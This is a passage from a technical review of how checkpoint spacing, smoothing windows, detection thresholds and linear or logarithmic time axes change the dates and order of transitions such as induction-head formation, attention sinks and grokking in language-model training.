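Olsson and colleagues used two very different snapshot schedules to measure the coincidence they reported in 2022. Their small models, with one to six layers, trained for 10,000 steps with a snapshot every 50 steps. At about a million tokens per step, a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens contains about 48 snapshots, and consecutive snapshots near the start of that window are only about 2% apart in training time.

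The full-scale models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers analysed 14 or 15 snapshots per model, one at each doubling from step 32 to step 131,072 and one or two more at the end. Step 2,048 comes at 2.15 billion tokens, just before the window opens. In the four smaller models, the next snapshot comes at about 4.3 billion tokens and is the only one inside the window. The two largest models began to use more tokens per step after step 2,048, so their next snapshot came at a higher token count. If tokens per step rose by an average of a third, that snapshot would have come after 5 billion tokens, leaving none in the window.

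On this schedule, induction heads and the gain in long-context prediction could emerge up to a factor of two apart in training steps, in either order, and still first appear at the same checkpoint. There are twelve doublings between step 32 and step 131,072, so two unrelated changes, each equally likely to fall in any doubling, would appear together about 8% of the time.

Olsson and colleagues listed "low time resolution" in the large models first among their reasons for caution, and wrote that co-occurrence with only 15 points in time is "less surprising and weaker evidence". They also found it harder to judge the shape of the large models' curves. They still rated the timing evidence as medium for both small and large models.

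Their main argument against chance was that two sharp transitions would be very unlikely to coincide in so many models. But the models aren't independent, since most of them were trained on the same data in the same order. If two unrelated processes both tend to finish near 3 billion tokens, they will coincide in model after model. Repetition therefore shows that the timing is stable, but not that the transitions share a cause. The dense snapshots of the small models are better evidence.

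Barez and colleagues still describe these changes as falling within the same window. This matches the evidence, because a shared window doesn't imply an order.

### Induction heads and attention sinks in three models

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) asked whether induction heads and attention sinks form in a single transition. An attention sink is a head that sends much of its attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Xu used about ten checkpoints, spaced roughly logarithmically, from each of three models: Pythia 1B, the July 2024 version of OLMo 1B, and OLMoE. Each model has about a billion parameters active per token.

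Each test sequence consists of random tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A appears again at the end. For each head, Xu measured the attention from the final A to the earlier B (the induction pattern) or to the first token (the sink pattern), relative to a baseline for other positions. The thresholds are 50 times the baseline for an induction head and 30 times for a sink. Xu dated each event to the first sampled checkpoint that meets its threshold, so the limits derived above apply directly.

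| Events compared | First event, billions of tokens | Second event, billions of tokens | Reported ratio | Possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three induction heads, then 10% of heads are sinks | 1.07 to 6.3 | 1.07 to 6.3 | Tie | 0.17 to 5.9 |
| OLMo: three induction heads, then 50% of heads are sinks | 10 to 23 | 117 to 264 | 11.5 | 5.1 to 26 |
| OLMoE: three induction heads, then 50% of heads are sinks | 0 to 20 | 104 to 419 | 21 | At least 5.2 |
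| Pythia, one head: spectral signal rises, then induction pattern appears | 0.13 to 0.54 | 1.07 to 6.3 | 12 | 2 to 47 |

In Pythia, the sinks and the induction heads are both absent at step 512 and present at step 3,000, so either could have formed at almost six times the step count of the other. Xu calls the tie a limit of checkpoint resolution and does not treat it as evidence of a single transition. This reading is right, especially because the interval is so wide. If two unrelated changes were equally likely at any point in log time after step 512, they would first appear at the same checkpoint about 26% of the time.

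Xu adds that finer checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000 would be needed to separate the events. Pythia has two in that range, at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The paper uses the one at step 1,000 in a separate check of measurement noise. The strongest head there already scored 125 times the baseline for the induction pattern, so at least one induction head had formed by then. There is no matching count of sinks for that step. Counting both kinds of head at steps 1,000 and 2,000 would take little work and might well show which formed first.

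The choice of threshold matters more when checkpoints are far apart. At step 3,000, 14 of Pythia's 128 heads (10.9%) were sinks. A threshold of 12% instead of 10% would have moved the sink date to the next sampled checkpoint, step 10,000, and put induction heads first instead of tied with sinks. At step 10,000, 38 heads (29.7%) were sinks, one short of the 30% milestone, so the recorded date for that milestone is step 38,000, nearly four times as many steps into training.

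The OLMo result is much stronger. Even if the third induction head formed as late as 23 billion tokens and sinks reached half of all heads just after 117 billion, the ratio would still be 5.1. The reported ratio of 11.5 is one value in a wide range, but induction heads clearly came first in this run. Xu did not retrain any of the models with another random seed, so the order might differ in a repeat.

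That conclusion partly depends on each event happening only once. In all three models, every head that became a sink was still one at every later sampled checkpoint. Induction heads are less stable, and the two strongest early ones in OLMoE fell from more than 150 times the baseline to 3 times or less by the end of training. But if OLMo had three induction heads at some earlier point and then lost one, its true induction date would be earlier than 10 billion tokens and the lead would be even longer, so the lower limit of 5.1 would still hold.

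The paper's results conflict on when the third OLMo head passed the threshold. One table shows three heads past it at 23 billion tokens. Another shows the last of the final circuit's three heads passing it only at the end of training, at 3,048 billion tokens, although the text reports that no heads dropped out in between. That table also shows two of the final heads in place by 10 billion tokens. Dating induction by two heads instead of three avoids the conflict and does not change the order of the transitions, with a ratio of at least 11.7.

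OLMoE's induction heads were already present at the first checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. Their lead over the sinks is therefore at least 5.2, with no useful upper limit. This lead also depends on dating the sinks by the halfway mark. With the 10% mark, the sinks appear at 41 billion tokens, one checkpoint after the induction heads, and the two could have formed almost simultaneously. Previous-token heads also reached their milestone by the first checkpoint, so their order relative to induction heads is unknown.

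Comparisons between these models can also reverse, because their checkpoint schedules differ. The recorded induction date is about 6 billion tokens in Pythia and 20 billion in OLMoE. But the OLMoE interval extends back to the start of training, so that model could have formed its induction heads first.

The same risk applies to dates from different papers about one model. Bayazit and colleagues studied the same OLMo version at 2, 4, 33 and about 3,000 billion tokens, while the first three checkpoints in the Xu study are at 2, 10 and 23 billion. A head that formed at 3 billion tokens would be dated to 10 billion in the Xu study, while a grammatical ability that appeared at 3.5 billion would be dated to 4 billion in the Bayazit study. Anyone comparing the two papers would wrongly conclude that the ability came before the head.

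In another OLMo comparison, the size of the lead depends on a single early reading. Xu reports that the first sink appeared in layer 4 at 10 billion tokens and that layer 2 had none until 264 billion, about 26 times as many. But the paper's head counts show no sinks in any layer at 23 or 52 billion tokens. By those counts, layers 3, 4 and 5 acquired sinks between 52 and 117 billion tokens, and layer 2 did so between 117 and 264 billion. Layer 4 then leads layer 2 by only one checkpoint, and the true ratio of their onset token counts could be anything from just over 1 to 5.1.

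### A twelvefold lead in one attention head

The same study follows a possible early sign of head formation. For each head, Xu collected the output at the final A across 2,000 test sequences and calculated how many directions those outputs spread over. If σₖ are the singular values of the collected outputs and pₖ = σₖ² / Σσ² is each one's share, the signal is

PR = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

The participation ratio (PR) is close to 1 if the outputs all lie along one direction and rises as they vary in more directions. A head that responds to the content of a text should therefore have a higher PR than one that produces nearly the same output for every text.

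In the Pythia head L4·H4 (layer 4, head 4), this signal was 2.6 at step 64 and 27 at step 256. The head's induction score was only 3.9 times the baseline at step 512 but 172 times the baseline by step 3,000. The reported 12-fold lead is step 3,000 divided by step 256. Based on these readings, the lead could be anywhere from 2-fold (step 256 to step 512) to 47-fold (step 64 to step 3,000).

The signal rose first under this definition, with a real lead of at least a factor of 2. The figure of 12 is not really a measurement of the lead's size, which could be anywhere from 2 to 47. The upper limit would fall to about 16 if L4·H4 was also the head that scored 125 times the baseline at step 1,000, but the noise check gives only the highest score at that step, not the head it came from.

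Even the order depends on the threshold used to define a rise. The signal fell from 27 at step 256 to 13 at step 512, then reached its maximum of 48 at step 3,000. A threshold of 10 puts the rise at step 256, but a threshold of 30 puts it at step 3,000, the same checkpoint as the induction pattern, so either could have come first.

The companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), defines a formation event as the first checkpoint at which a head passes the threshold for its attention pattern. Its headline finding is that the spectral signal comes before formation, but its detailed claim is that the signal is elevated "at or before" formation, which includes ties. In the three models, the signal led formation by one or two checkpoints for the induction heads. For the plotted previous-token heads, the two fell on the same checkpoint, so the attention pattern could have appeared first.

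A signal can also be elevated without having just changed. Xu notes that the participation ratio of heads in Pythia's first layer (layer 0) starts at about 60, before the heads have learned anything, and then collapses to between 2 and 30. By the "at or before" standard, a value that was high from the start would appear to be an early sign of whatever the head did later. L4·H4 began near 2, so its rise doesn't have this problem.

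### Jumps that could be ramps

Wide gaps between checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden. If checkpoints are saved at steps 1,000 and 2,000, a signal that climbs steadily from step 1,100 to step 1,900 will look like an instant jump. If a change lasts w steps and the checkpoints are g steps apart, with w smaller than g, the whole change falls inside one gap with probability 1 − w/g. When two gradual changes fall inside the same gap, they can look like one abrupt event even if they overlap only partly.

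Uneven checkpoint spacing can create apparent jumps even when a score rises at a constant rate. Suppose a score rises by the same amount at every step, from 0 at the start of training to 1 at step 16,384. If checkpoints are saved each time the step count doubles, half of the total rise falls between the last two, at steps 8,192 and 16,384. A researcher who looked for the largest difference between neighbouring checkpoints would mistakenly date a transition to that interval.

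The sinks in OLMo may only seem to form sharply because the checkpoints are far apart. Sinks made up 7.4% of heads at 117 billion tokens and 70.3% at 264 billion. Xu describes this as a sharp phase transition, in contrast to gradual ramps in the other two models. But the two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens, or 70,000 steps, apart, which is about half the length of Pythia's training run. A linear increase over that interval would fit both measurements exactly.

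Average slopes allow a fairer comparison, and they depend heavily on the time axis.

| Model | Tokens | Share of heads that are sinks | Average rise per billion tokens | Average rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 117 to 264 billion | 7.4% to 70.3% | 0.43 points | 54 points |
| OLMoE | 20 to 104 billion | 3.5% to 42.2% | 0.46 points | 16 points |
| Pythia | 6.3 to 21 billion | 10.9% to 29.7% | 1.3 points | 11 points |

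Per token, OLMo's supposedly sharp rise was no faster on average than OLMoE's ramp and about a third as fast as Pythia's. In log time, it was more than three times as fast as either. The data therefore support a faster rise in OLMo only in log time, and they don't show a sudden jump on either axis. The real change could still have been abrupt, since the steepest part of a curve can be much steeper than its average slope. Xu acknowledges in the limitations that the underlying transition could be sharper or smoother than it looks.

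Xu treats OLMo and OLMoE as trained on the same dataset, DCLM, and concludes that OLMoE's transition is gradual while OLMo's is sharp because OLMoE uses only some of its parameters for each token. However, AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* lists the training data as a version of Dolma, a different dataset, and Bayazit and colleagues also treat Dolma as the data for this model. The two models may therefore differ in data as well as architecture. The difference in sharpness may also come partly from where the checkpoints fall.

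More checkpoints could probably settle the shape of the OLMo curve without new training. Xu describes the checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens as adjacent among those published, but the release appears to be much denser. AI2's model card listed checkpoints for every 1,000 steps as coming soon. Bayazit and colleagues have since used checkpoints from the same release at 4 and 33 billion tokens, neither of which Xu used. They chose this version over the newer OLMo 2 because it has more frequent checkpoints.

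Released checkpoints therefore very likely exist inside the gap. If the 1,000-step spacing holds throughout, there are 69 between steps 56,000 and 126,000. At step 91,000, halfway through the gap, the share of sinks would be near 39% if it rose steadily, but almost certainly close to 7% or 70% if it jumped abruptly.

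## Smoothing and rolling windows that span several checkpoints

Many detectors combine a window of several checkpoints, either to reduce noise or because the quantity they measure, such as the model's direction of movement through parameter space, can't be computed from a single checkpoint. The length of the window limits the time resolution, however close together the checkpoints are.

### How a window moves a boundary

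Suppose a researcher has a checkpoint every 200 steps, and a signal jumps from 0 to 1 between steps 4,800 and 5,000. The average of the last three readings is 1/3 at step 5,000 and 2/3 at step 5,200, so it passes one half at step 5,200. The average of the last ten readings rises by 0.1 per checkpoint and reaches one half at step 5,800. If two detectors used these averages and marked the transition at one half, their results for the same signal would differ by 600 steps.

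Both of these are trailing windows, which are dated by their last checkpoint. A trailing average can delay a boundary but can't make it early. A centred window is dated by its middle, so half of its readings come from later in training. This removes most of the delay at a threshold of one half, but the average starts to rise before the signal does. At a threshold of 10%, a centred window of ten checkpoints puts the boundary at step 4,100. The smoothed signal would then appear to change 900 steps before an unsmoothed signal that jumped at the same moment.

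The table gives the boundary for this one jump under different thresholds, window lengths and dating conventions.

| Threshold | Window (checkpoints) | Dated by last checkpoint | Dated by middle | Dated by first checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 5,000 | 4,800 | 4,600 |
| 10% | 10 | 5,000 | 4,100 | 3,200 |
| 50% | 3 | 5,200 | 5,000 | 4,800 |
| 50% | 10 | 5,800 | 4,900 | 4,000 |
| 99% | 3 | 5,400 | 5,200 | 5,000 |
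| 99% | 10 | 6,800 | 5,900 | 5,000 |

In general, let the window hold W checkpoints spaced g steps apart. The average first reaches a fraction q of the jump when k readings in the window come from after it, where k is qW rounded up to a whole number. Relative to the first checkpoint that shows the jump, the boundary moves by

Suppose checkpoints are spaced g apart and a transition is detected in a rolling window of W checkpoints that ends at checkpoint k. Measured from checkpoint 1, the transition is dated to (k − 1)g if the window is dated by its last checkpoint, (k − 1)g − (W − 1)g/2 if it is dated by its middle, and (k − W)g if it is dated by its first checkpoint.

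For a sharp jump, a researcher can subtract this shift. If the shape of the change is unknown, it is safer to assume the change could have happened anywhere in the span the window covers. A window of ten checkpoints spaced 200 steps apart widens the bracketing interval from 200 steps to 2,000, and the limits on any lag widen accordingly.

Using later data is harmless for describing a finished run. The bend formula of Chen and colleagues and the Gaussian-process smoothing that Hoogland and colleagues apply to LLC curves both use later data. This becomes a problem when a researcher presents the resulting lead as a warning that was available during training.

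### A lag that changes sign with the window

*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) gives an example of how much the window matters. The study collects W consecutive parameter updates into a matrix, where each update is the difference between one checkpoint's parameters and the next's. A singular-value decomposition splits the movement into independent directions and gives each a singular value that measures the size of the movement along it. The signal is the ratio of one singular value to the next, and a high ratio means that a few directions dominate the movement. The calculation repeats each time the window slides forward by one update.

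Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, for 10,000 steps with four random seeds. Xu also followed the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from step 13,800 to step 25,600, with a switch to a different text dataset at step 17,800. Both models had checkpoints every 200 steps, so a window of ten updates covers 2,000 steps.

To find which signal moved first, Xu removed a smooth trend from both the ratio and the validation loss (the loss on held-out text), then found the shift between the two series that gave the strongest correlation. Which signal appeared to lead depended on the window. In the table, a positive lag means the ratio leads, and a lag of one checkpoint is 200 steps.

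| Model | Window (updates) | Span (steps) | Lag (checkpoints) | Size of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 10 | 2,000 | −1 | 0.74 |
| TinyStories | 15 | 3,000 | −2 | 0.09 |
| TinyStories | 20 | 4,000 | +1 | 0.55 |
| TinyStories | 25 | 5,000 | +4 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 2,000 | −1 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 20 | 4,000 | 0 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 30 | 6,000 | +2 | 0.88 |

Two of the four TinyStories correlations are close to zero, so their lags mean little. The other two lags differ by two checkpoints. The value at window 10 is identical to the one reported separately for seed 42, so this comparison appears to describe a single seed. At window 10, the loss led by one to three checkpoints in all four seeds, but the correlation was as low as 0.19 in one.

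The first GPT-2 row in the table uses the ratio of the third singular value to the fourth, while the others use the ratio of the first to the second. The first-to-second ratio had a lag of −2 at window 10, so using it throughout gives lags of −2, 0 and +2, which show the reversal more clearly than the table does.

The checkpoints are the same throughout, so the reversal comes from the analysis, not from a change in the order of events during training. Xu argues that longer windows take in more history, which lets the ratio become a leading indicator. But more history normally makes a trailing measure slower to respond. Lengthening a window from 10 to 20 updates moves its midpoint five checkpoints further from each end, so the ratio should shift about five checkpoints later if it is dated by the end of the window and about five earlier if it is dated by the start.

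The paper's formal definition dates each window by its first update, which would produce a shift in the reported direction. On that convention, computing a 20-update ratio dated to step 4,000 requires parameters from step 8,000, so a lead of one checkpoint gives no advance warning. But the paper isn't consistent about this. It reports correlations for ten-update windows of GPT-2 up to step 25,000, whereas windows dated by their start would stop at step 23,600. If the lags also used end dates, the reversal would need another explanation. The dating convention alone could move the lags by more than the observed shift, so the lags are weak evidence of whether the loss or the ratio changes first.

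*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), a longer paper by the same researcher, reports a different lag for TinyStories at the same window length. The loss leads by about five window positions, which Xu attributes to the matrix being "a lagged summary of the trajectory". Five positions is half of a ten-update window, about the delay a trailing average would add if the loss and the updates had changed together. For GPT-2, the correlation is strongest at zero lag. The longer paper uses whichever ratio is largest in each window instead of a fixed one, so its lags aren't directly comparable with those in the shorter paper.

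Half a window is only a rough estimate of the delay, because singular values can respond quickly to one unusual update. After the dataset switch at step 17,800, three detection methods applied to the GPT-2 ratio dated the change to step 18,000 or 18,200. A 2,000-step window can therefore reveal an abrupt event within one or two checkpoints, but the end of the event's effects is much harder to date because the unusual update stays in the window for ten checkpoints.

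This memory may account for part of what looks like a separate stage. Every ten-update window ending between steps 17,800 and 19,600 includes the update that spans the switch. Xu finds that the correlation between the ratio and the loss was strongly negative before the switch, became strongly positive from about step 18,000 to step 20,000, and later turned negative again. The positive stretch is almost exactly as long as the window, though the change may be real, since the model was also improving quickly on the new data at the time.

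In the TinyStories runs, the ratio collapses at about step 7,500, and the loss levels off 0 to 200 steps later. Xu treats these events as simultaneous at this window's resolution, which is right because the window is at least ten times as long as the lag.

### Three to seven updates before grokking

A rolling window gives no value until it has filled, which can be a serious limitation when a transition comes early. Xu's study of early-warning signals for grokking, described earlier, also applies a rolling analysis to updates of the attention weights. In one of its two tasks, Dyck, a small transformer reads a string of brackets and predicts how deeply they are nested. In the other, SCAN, it translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

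The Dyck models first reached 95% test accuracy between steps 600 and 1,400. With a checkpoint every 200 steps, that left only three to seven updates between consecutive checkpoints before the transition, so Xu used windows of three updates for Dyck and five for SCAN. In the run that reached 95% at step 600, a three-update window fits only once before the transition, and the single value it gives can't show a trend. Xu therefore retrained that run with a checkpoint every 50 steps, and one SCAN run with a checkpoint every 100.

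The signal was the gap between the squares of the second and third singular values. In all six runs that grokked, it fell by a factor of 4.5 to 50 from an earlier peak to the grokking step. It fell steadily in the four runs with the original checkpoints but oscillated in the two reruns with denser checkpoints. Xu concludes that sparser checkpoints smooth out these oscillations.

A 200-step update is the sum of four 50-step updates, so parameter movements that reverse within those 200 steps cancel out. The window also shrinks from 600 steps to 150 in the dense Dyck rerun. The dense signal is therefore a different measurement, not just a finer sampling of the old one.

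The published comparison uses different seeds, so the oscillations could also be peculiar to those two runs. Recomputing the signal from every fourth checkpoint of the dense Dyck rerun would test this. Dates from a run and its dense rerun are also not always interchangeable, since the paper puts grokking at step 2,500 in the original SCAN run and at step 3,000 in its dense rerun.

Xu's longer paper notes that the same gap also declined in runs without weight decay, none of which grokked, but gradually over the whole run. A decline is therefore a warning of grokking only if it is concentrated in a short part of the run, and a long window blurs that concentration.

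A rule that requires several readings in a row also acts as a window. For three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001, the early-warning study dates grokking both by the first reading of at least 95% accuracy and by the rule of three consecutive readings described earlier.

| Seed | Onset of warning signal | First reading of 95% | Lead | Three readings of 98% | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 200 | 600 | 400 | 2,900 | 2,700 |
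| 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 4,400 | 4,200 |
| 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 7,500 | 7,300 |

The average lead is 800 steps under the first rule and about 4,700 under the second. Some of this difference comes from the higher threshold rather than the repeated readings. Either date is defensible, depending on whether the aim is to find when the model first generalises or when it does so reliably.

The choice of rule for dating grokking can even determine whether a signal precedes it. In seed 42, the share of parameter movement along its main direction peaks at step 600. Xu dates grokking to step 2,900 and so reports that the peak comes 2,300 steps earlier. Under the first-reading rule, grokking also occurs at step 600.

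That share comes from an expanding window, which includes every checkpoint since the start of training. On SCAN, the share kept rising through grokking, and Xu suggests that the model may have been consolidating its encoder, one of its two main components. The window could also contribute to the rise. It includes more checkpoints as training continues, so movement in a new direction lowers the main direction's share more slowly.

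### The 1,020-step lead of spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, report a lead that is long enough to survive its checkpoint spacing. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and measured how widely the models' internal states varied. If pₖ is the share of the variance along the kth principal direction, and there are d directions, the measure is

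H = −(Σ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln d.

This spectral entropy is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all directions and 0 if it all lies along one. In these models, with 128 directions, it fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to about 0.61 at grokking.

The researchers evaluated the models every 200 steps. They dated the entropy collapse to the first evaluation at which H had dropped by more than 0.05 over five evaluations, or 1,000 steps, and dated grokking to when test accuracy reached 99%. The collapse preceded grokking in all 10 seeds, by an average of 1,020 steps (95% confidence interval 890 to 1,140). Grokking came at step 14,360 on average.

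This lead is five times the largest error that the 200-step grid could cause, so the grid can't explain it. The window doesn't explain it either, because a trailing rule tends to place the collapse late, which would shorten the lead.

The size of the lead still depends on the rule. H fell by about 0.012 per 1,000 steps on average between the start of training and grokking. The rule requires a drop of 0.05 in 1,000 steps, which is about four times as fast, so it detects a late, steep part of a decline that had been under way for most of the run. A smaller required drop would probably give a longer lead, with more risk of false alarms.

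The same rule worked less well on a second task, composing permutations of five objects. All ten seeds grokked, but the rule detected a collapse beforehand in only five. Truong and colleagues blame the 1,000-step window, which is long for models that grokked at about step 4,380. Their explanation is plausible and could be tested with a shorter window.

The paper also describes the result as H crossing a critical threshold of 0.609 before grokking in every run. This is a different event, and the claim is doubtful because the researchers set the threshold by averaging H at the grokking step across seeds. Those values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some runs must have been above the threshold when they grokked.

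In five replication runs, H at the grokking step was 0.555, 0.607, 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654, so three models were still above the 0.609 threshold. If H declined steadily, as the paper describes, those models crossed the threshold after grokking. The 1,020-step lead was measured with the rolling-drop rule and doesn't apply to the threshold crossing, although the paper's practical guidance treats the rolling drop and the crossing as one event.

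A third figure, an average advance warning of 12,370 steps, comes from a formula that predicts the remaining time from the distance between H and the threshold. The warning starts when the prediction first comes within 20% of the true grokking time, so a prediction that passes through the right value by chance would count. The researchers give an uncertainty of about 6,000 steps either way for an individual run.

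Their intervention mixed a little of one example's internal state into another's, which kept H from collapsing as usual and delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. This result doesn't depend on dating the collapse, and it supports a causal role for the collapse, though the mixing may have disrupted training in other ways. Collapse isn't sufficient for grokking, since H also fell sharply in a simpler network without attention that never generalised.

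### Granger causality between checkpoints

Some studies go beyond comparing dates and test whether one series helps to predict another. Series Y is said to Granger-cause series X if Y's past improves predictions of X beyond what X's own past provides. For two single signals, the usual measure is

F = ln(prediction error variance using X's past / prediction error variance using both pasts),

which is zero if Y adds nothing. Despite the name, it measures predictive information, and a third process that drives both series can produce it.

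Xu applied such tests to the GPT-2 ratio and validation loss, and the result again depended on the window.

| Window (updates) | p-value, ratio predicts loss | p-value, loss predicts ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.046 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.093 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 0.003 |

The evidence favours the loss as the predictor with a window of 10 updates and the ratio with a window of 20. At 30, both directions are significant at the 0.05 level, but the p-value is smaller for the loss. In the correlation analysis, however, the ratio led by its largest margin at 30. The two methods therefore give different results for how a longer window affects which quantity leads.

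Xu warns that about 50 checkpoints give limited statistical power and that the p-values should be interpreted cautiously. Overlap makes the problem worse because neighbouring ten-update windows share nine updates. The 59 updates contain only five non-overlapping windows of ten, two of twenty or one of thirty.

The spacing of the readings also affects what such a test can find. Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, analysed this for brain recordings, which sample a continuous process at regular intervals. Earlier work had shown that coarse sampling can make an influence appear where none exists. Barnett and Seth focused on the opposite error, in which coarse sampling makes a real influence too weak to detect.

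In their worked example, one signal influences another after 30 milliseconds, and disturbances in the two signals fade over about 5 or 6 milliseconds. The measured causality peaks when the sampling interval is slightly longer than the 30-millisecond delay, then decays exponentially. At long intervals, each additional 30 milliseconds divides it by about 150. It also has a pronounced dip at intervals between 15 and 30 milliseconds, so sampling more often doesn't always help.

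Checkpoint spacing could easily have a similar effect. If a change inside a network affects the loss 100 steps later and the disturbance fades within another few hundred, readings 1,000 steps apart may contain almost no trace of the influence. A negative Granger test on such readings is therefore weak evidence that no influence exists. The exact curve from the brain model won't apply to checkpoints, because it depends on that model's delays and linear equations.

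Barnett and Seth show that filtering a signal can change the strength of its Granger causality when predictions are made a finite time ahead, even if the filter uses only past values and can be undone exactly. Such a filter can't create causality where there was none. This guarantee doesn't cover an equal-weight moving average, which can't be undone. For example, it erases any oscillation whose period equals the window. The guarantee also doesn't cover centred windows, which use future values, or a ratio of singular values, which isn't a linear filter.

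The theory also assumes stationarity, meaning the averages, variability and relationships in the data stay the same over time. Training almost necessarily violates this, since the loss falls, the learning rate usually changes and a transition alters how the network behaves. The theory further assumes regular sampling, which holds for Xu's 200-step checkpoints but not for Pythia's early doubling schedule.

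Xu removed a smooth trend before measuring correlations. This makes each signal's average level steadier but can't make the relationship between two signals constant. In the GPT-2 run, the correlation between the ratio and the loss was about −0.95 late in pretraining, between 0.7 and 0.9 after the dataset changed, and between −0.5 and −0.8 once the model began to overfit. A single Granger test over the whole run fits one set of coefficients to all three stages, so its result depends partly on how many checkpoints come from each.

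## Linear or logarithmic time inside the detector

Slope-based detectors use the time axis to find transition dates, so switching from steps to log steps can reverse the order of two transitions, even with the same rule and the same checkpoints. Converting the dates to log steps after detection can't change their order.

### Which boundaries survive a change of axis

Let f(t) be a signal at step t, and let u be any other measure of time that always increases with t. The slope against the new measure is

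df/du = (df/dt) / (du/dt).

For u = ln t, du/dt is 1/t, so

df/d(ln t) = t · df/dt.

Measuring a slope against log time multiplies the linear-time slope by the step at which it occurs. A slope at step 100,000 therefore gets 100 times the weight of an equal linear-time slope at step 1,000.

Threshold crossings stay at the same step under any such change because the rule doesn't use slopes. A signal that first reaches 0.5 at step 3,000 does so on every axis. Peaks, troughs and other points where the slope is exactly zero also stay at the same step, since multiplying a zero slope by t still gives zero.

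Switching from linear to logarithmic time usually moves a curve's steepest point. Suppose a rising signal is steepest at step s in linear time. Its slope in log time is t · df/dt, which is smaller at every earlier step because t is smaller and df/dt is no greater. The steepest point in log time therefore can't come before s, and for a smooth curve it comes later. The sharpest bend also moves, because the second derivative in log time is t · df/dt + t² · d²f/dt², which depends on both the slope and the curvature in linear time.

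The choice of axis also affects whether a detector finds near-plateaus, where the slope is small but not zero. Suppose a signal drifts upward at a constant 0.001 per step throughout training, and a detector counts any slope below 5 per unit of ln t as a plateau. The slope in log time is 1 at step 1,000 and 100 at step 100,000, so the detector finds a plateau up to step 5,000 and none afterwards.

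### A transition that appears only in log time

A signal that follows f(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ) closes the same fraction of its remaining distance to 1 at every step, so no moment is special. In linear time, its slope is greatest at the start and then falls.

In log time, the slope is (t/τ)e^(−t/τ), which starts near zero, peaks at t = τ and falls towards zero again. The plot therefore looks like a sudden rise around τ with a plateau on either side. With τ = 10,000, the signal passes 10% at step 1,054 and 90% at step 23,026. On a log axis from step 1 to step 1 million, that rise takes up 22% of the width.

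A bend detector has the same problem. The curve never bends upward in linear time, but in log time it bends upward most sharply at 0.38τ, or step 3,820. A researcher working in log time could report that the transition began at step 3,820 and was fastest at step 10,000, and both dates would result from the choice of axis.

The log date can still show which of two signals is faster. If both follow this curve, one with τ = 1,000 and the other with τ = 10,000, their steepest points in log time are in the correct order. In linear time both are steepest at step 0, so the rule can't separate them.

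### Two signals that change places

The curve

f(t) = t^k / (τ^k + t^k)

reaches one half at step τ, and a larger k makes the rise sharper. Against ln t it is the familiar symmetrical S-curve, with its steepest point at τ. In linear time, setting the second derivative to zero gives (k − 1)τ^k = (k + 1)t^k, so the steepest point is at

t = τ((k − 1)/(k + 1))^(1/k).

Suppose signal A has k = 2 and τ = 10,000, and signal B has k = 4 and τ = 8,000. Common rules give the following dates for their transitions.

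| Rule | Time axis | A (step) | B (step) | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest point | Linear | 5,774 | 7,041 | A |
| Steepest point | Log | 10,000 | 8,000 | B |
| Sharpest upward bend | Linear | 0 | 4,560 | A |
| Sharpest upward bend | Log | 5,176 | 5,756 | A |
| First crossing of 10% | Any | 3,333 | 4,619 | A |
| First crossing of 50% | Any | 10,000 | 8,000 | B |
| First crossing of 90% | Any | 30,000 | 13,856 | B |

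Under the steepest-point rule, B comes 2,000 steps before A in log time but about 1,270 steps after A in linear time. The bend rule puts A first on both axes, by 4,560 steps in linear time and 580 in log time.

The step at which a curve crosses a threshold doesn't depend on the time axis, but which curve crosses first depends on the threshold. The two curves meet at step 6,400, where both equal 0.29, so A comes first for any threshold below 0.29 and B comes first for any threshold above it. A's rise starts earlier and finishes later than B's, so no single order fully describes the two changes.

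The axis matters less for sharper transitions. With k = 2, the step count grows ninefold as the signal rises from 10% to 90%, and the steepest point in linear time is 42% earlier than in log time. With k = 4, the step count grows threefold and the difference is 12%. With k = 10, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 and the difference is 2%. A researcher can therefore estimate how much the axis matters from the ratio of the step where a rise ends to the step where it begins.

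### Plateaus in the local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues use log time to find their stage boundaries because the LLC, like the loss, changes less as training progresses. They smooth the LLC curve with a Gaussian process (a flexible curve-fitting method), calculate its slope against log t, and place a boundary wherever the slope reaches zero.

At a peak or trough, the slope crosses zero, so the boundary is clear. If the LLC only levels off between two rises or two falls, the slope may come close to zero without reaching it. The procedure then accepts a boundary where the slope's magnitude is below a set tolerance and at a local minimum. The second condition prevents neighbouring checkpoints from counting as separate boundaries.

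Hoogland and colleagues state that the boundaries are sensitive to the intervals between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether one differentiates with respect to t or log t. Once these choices are made, the procedure needs no further human judgement. Another team could reproduce the boundaries by making the same choices, but other reasonable choices might produce different boundaries.

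Their second model, a small transformer trained on linear regression problems, probably has both kinds of boundary. Its first four stages end at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. The LLC is still rising at step 20,000 and falls over the third and fourth stages, so the boundary at step 40,000 is a peak and would remain if the axis changed. The boundary at step 126,000 lies between two falls, so it is probably a near-plateau and could move or disappear with a different axis or tolerance.

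The choice of time axis can move a near-plateau. One example is the sum of two curves of the earlier form, both with k = 2, one with τ = 1,000 and the other with τ = 100,000. The flattest point between its two rises is at step 10,000 in log time and at about step 13,500 in linear time.

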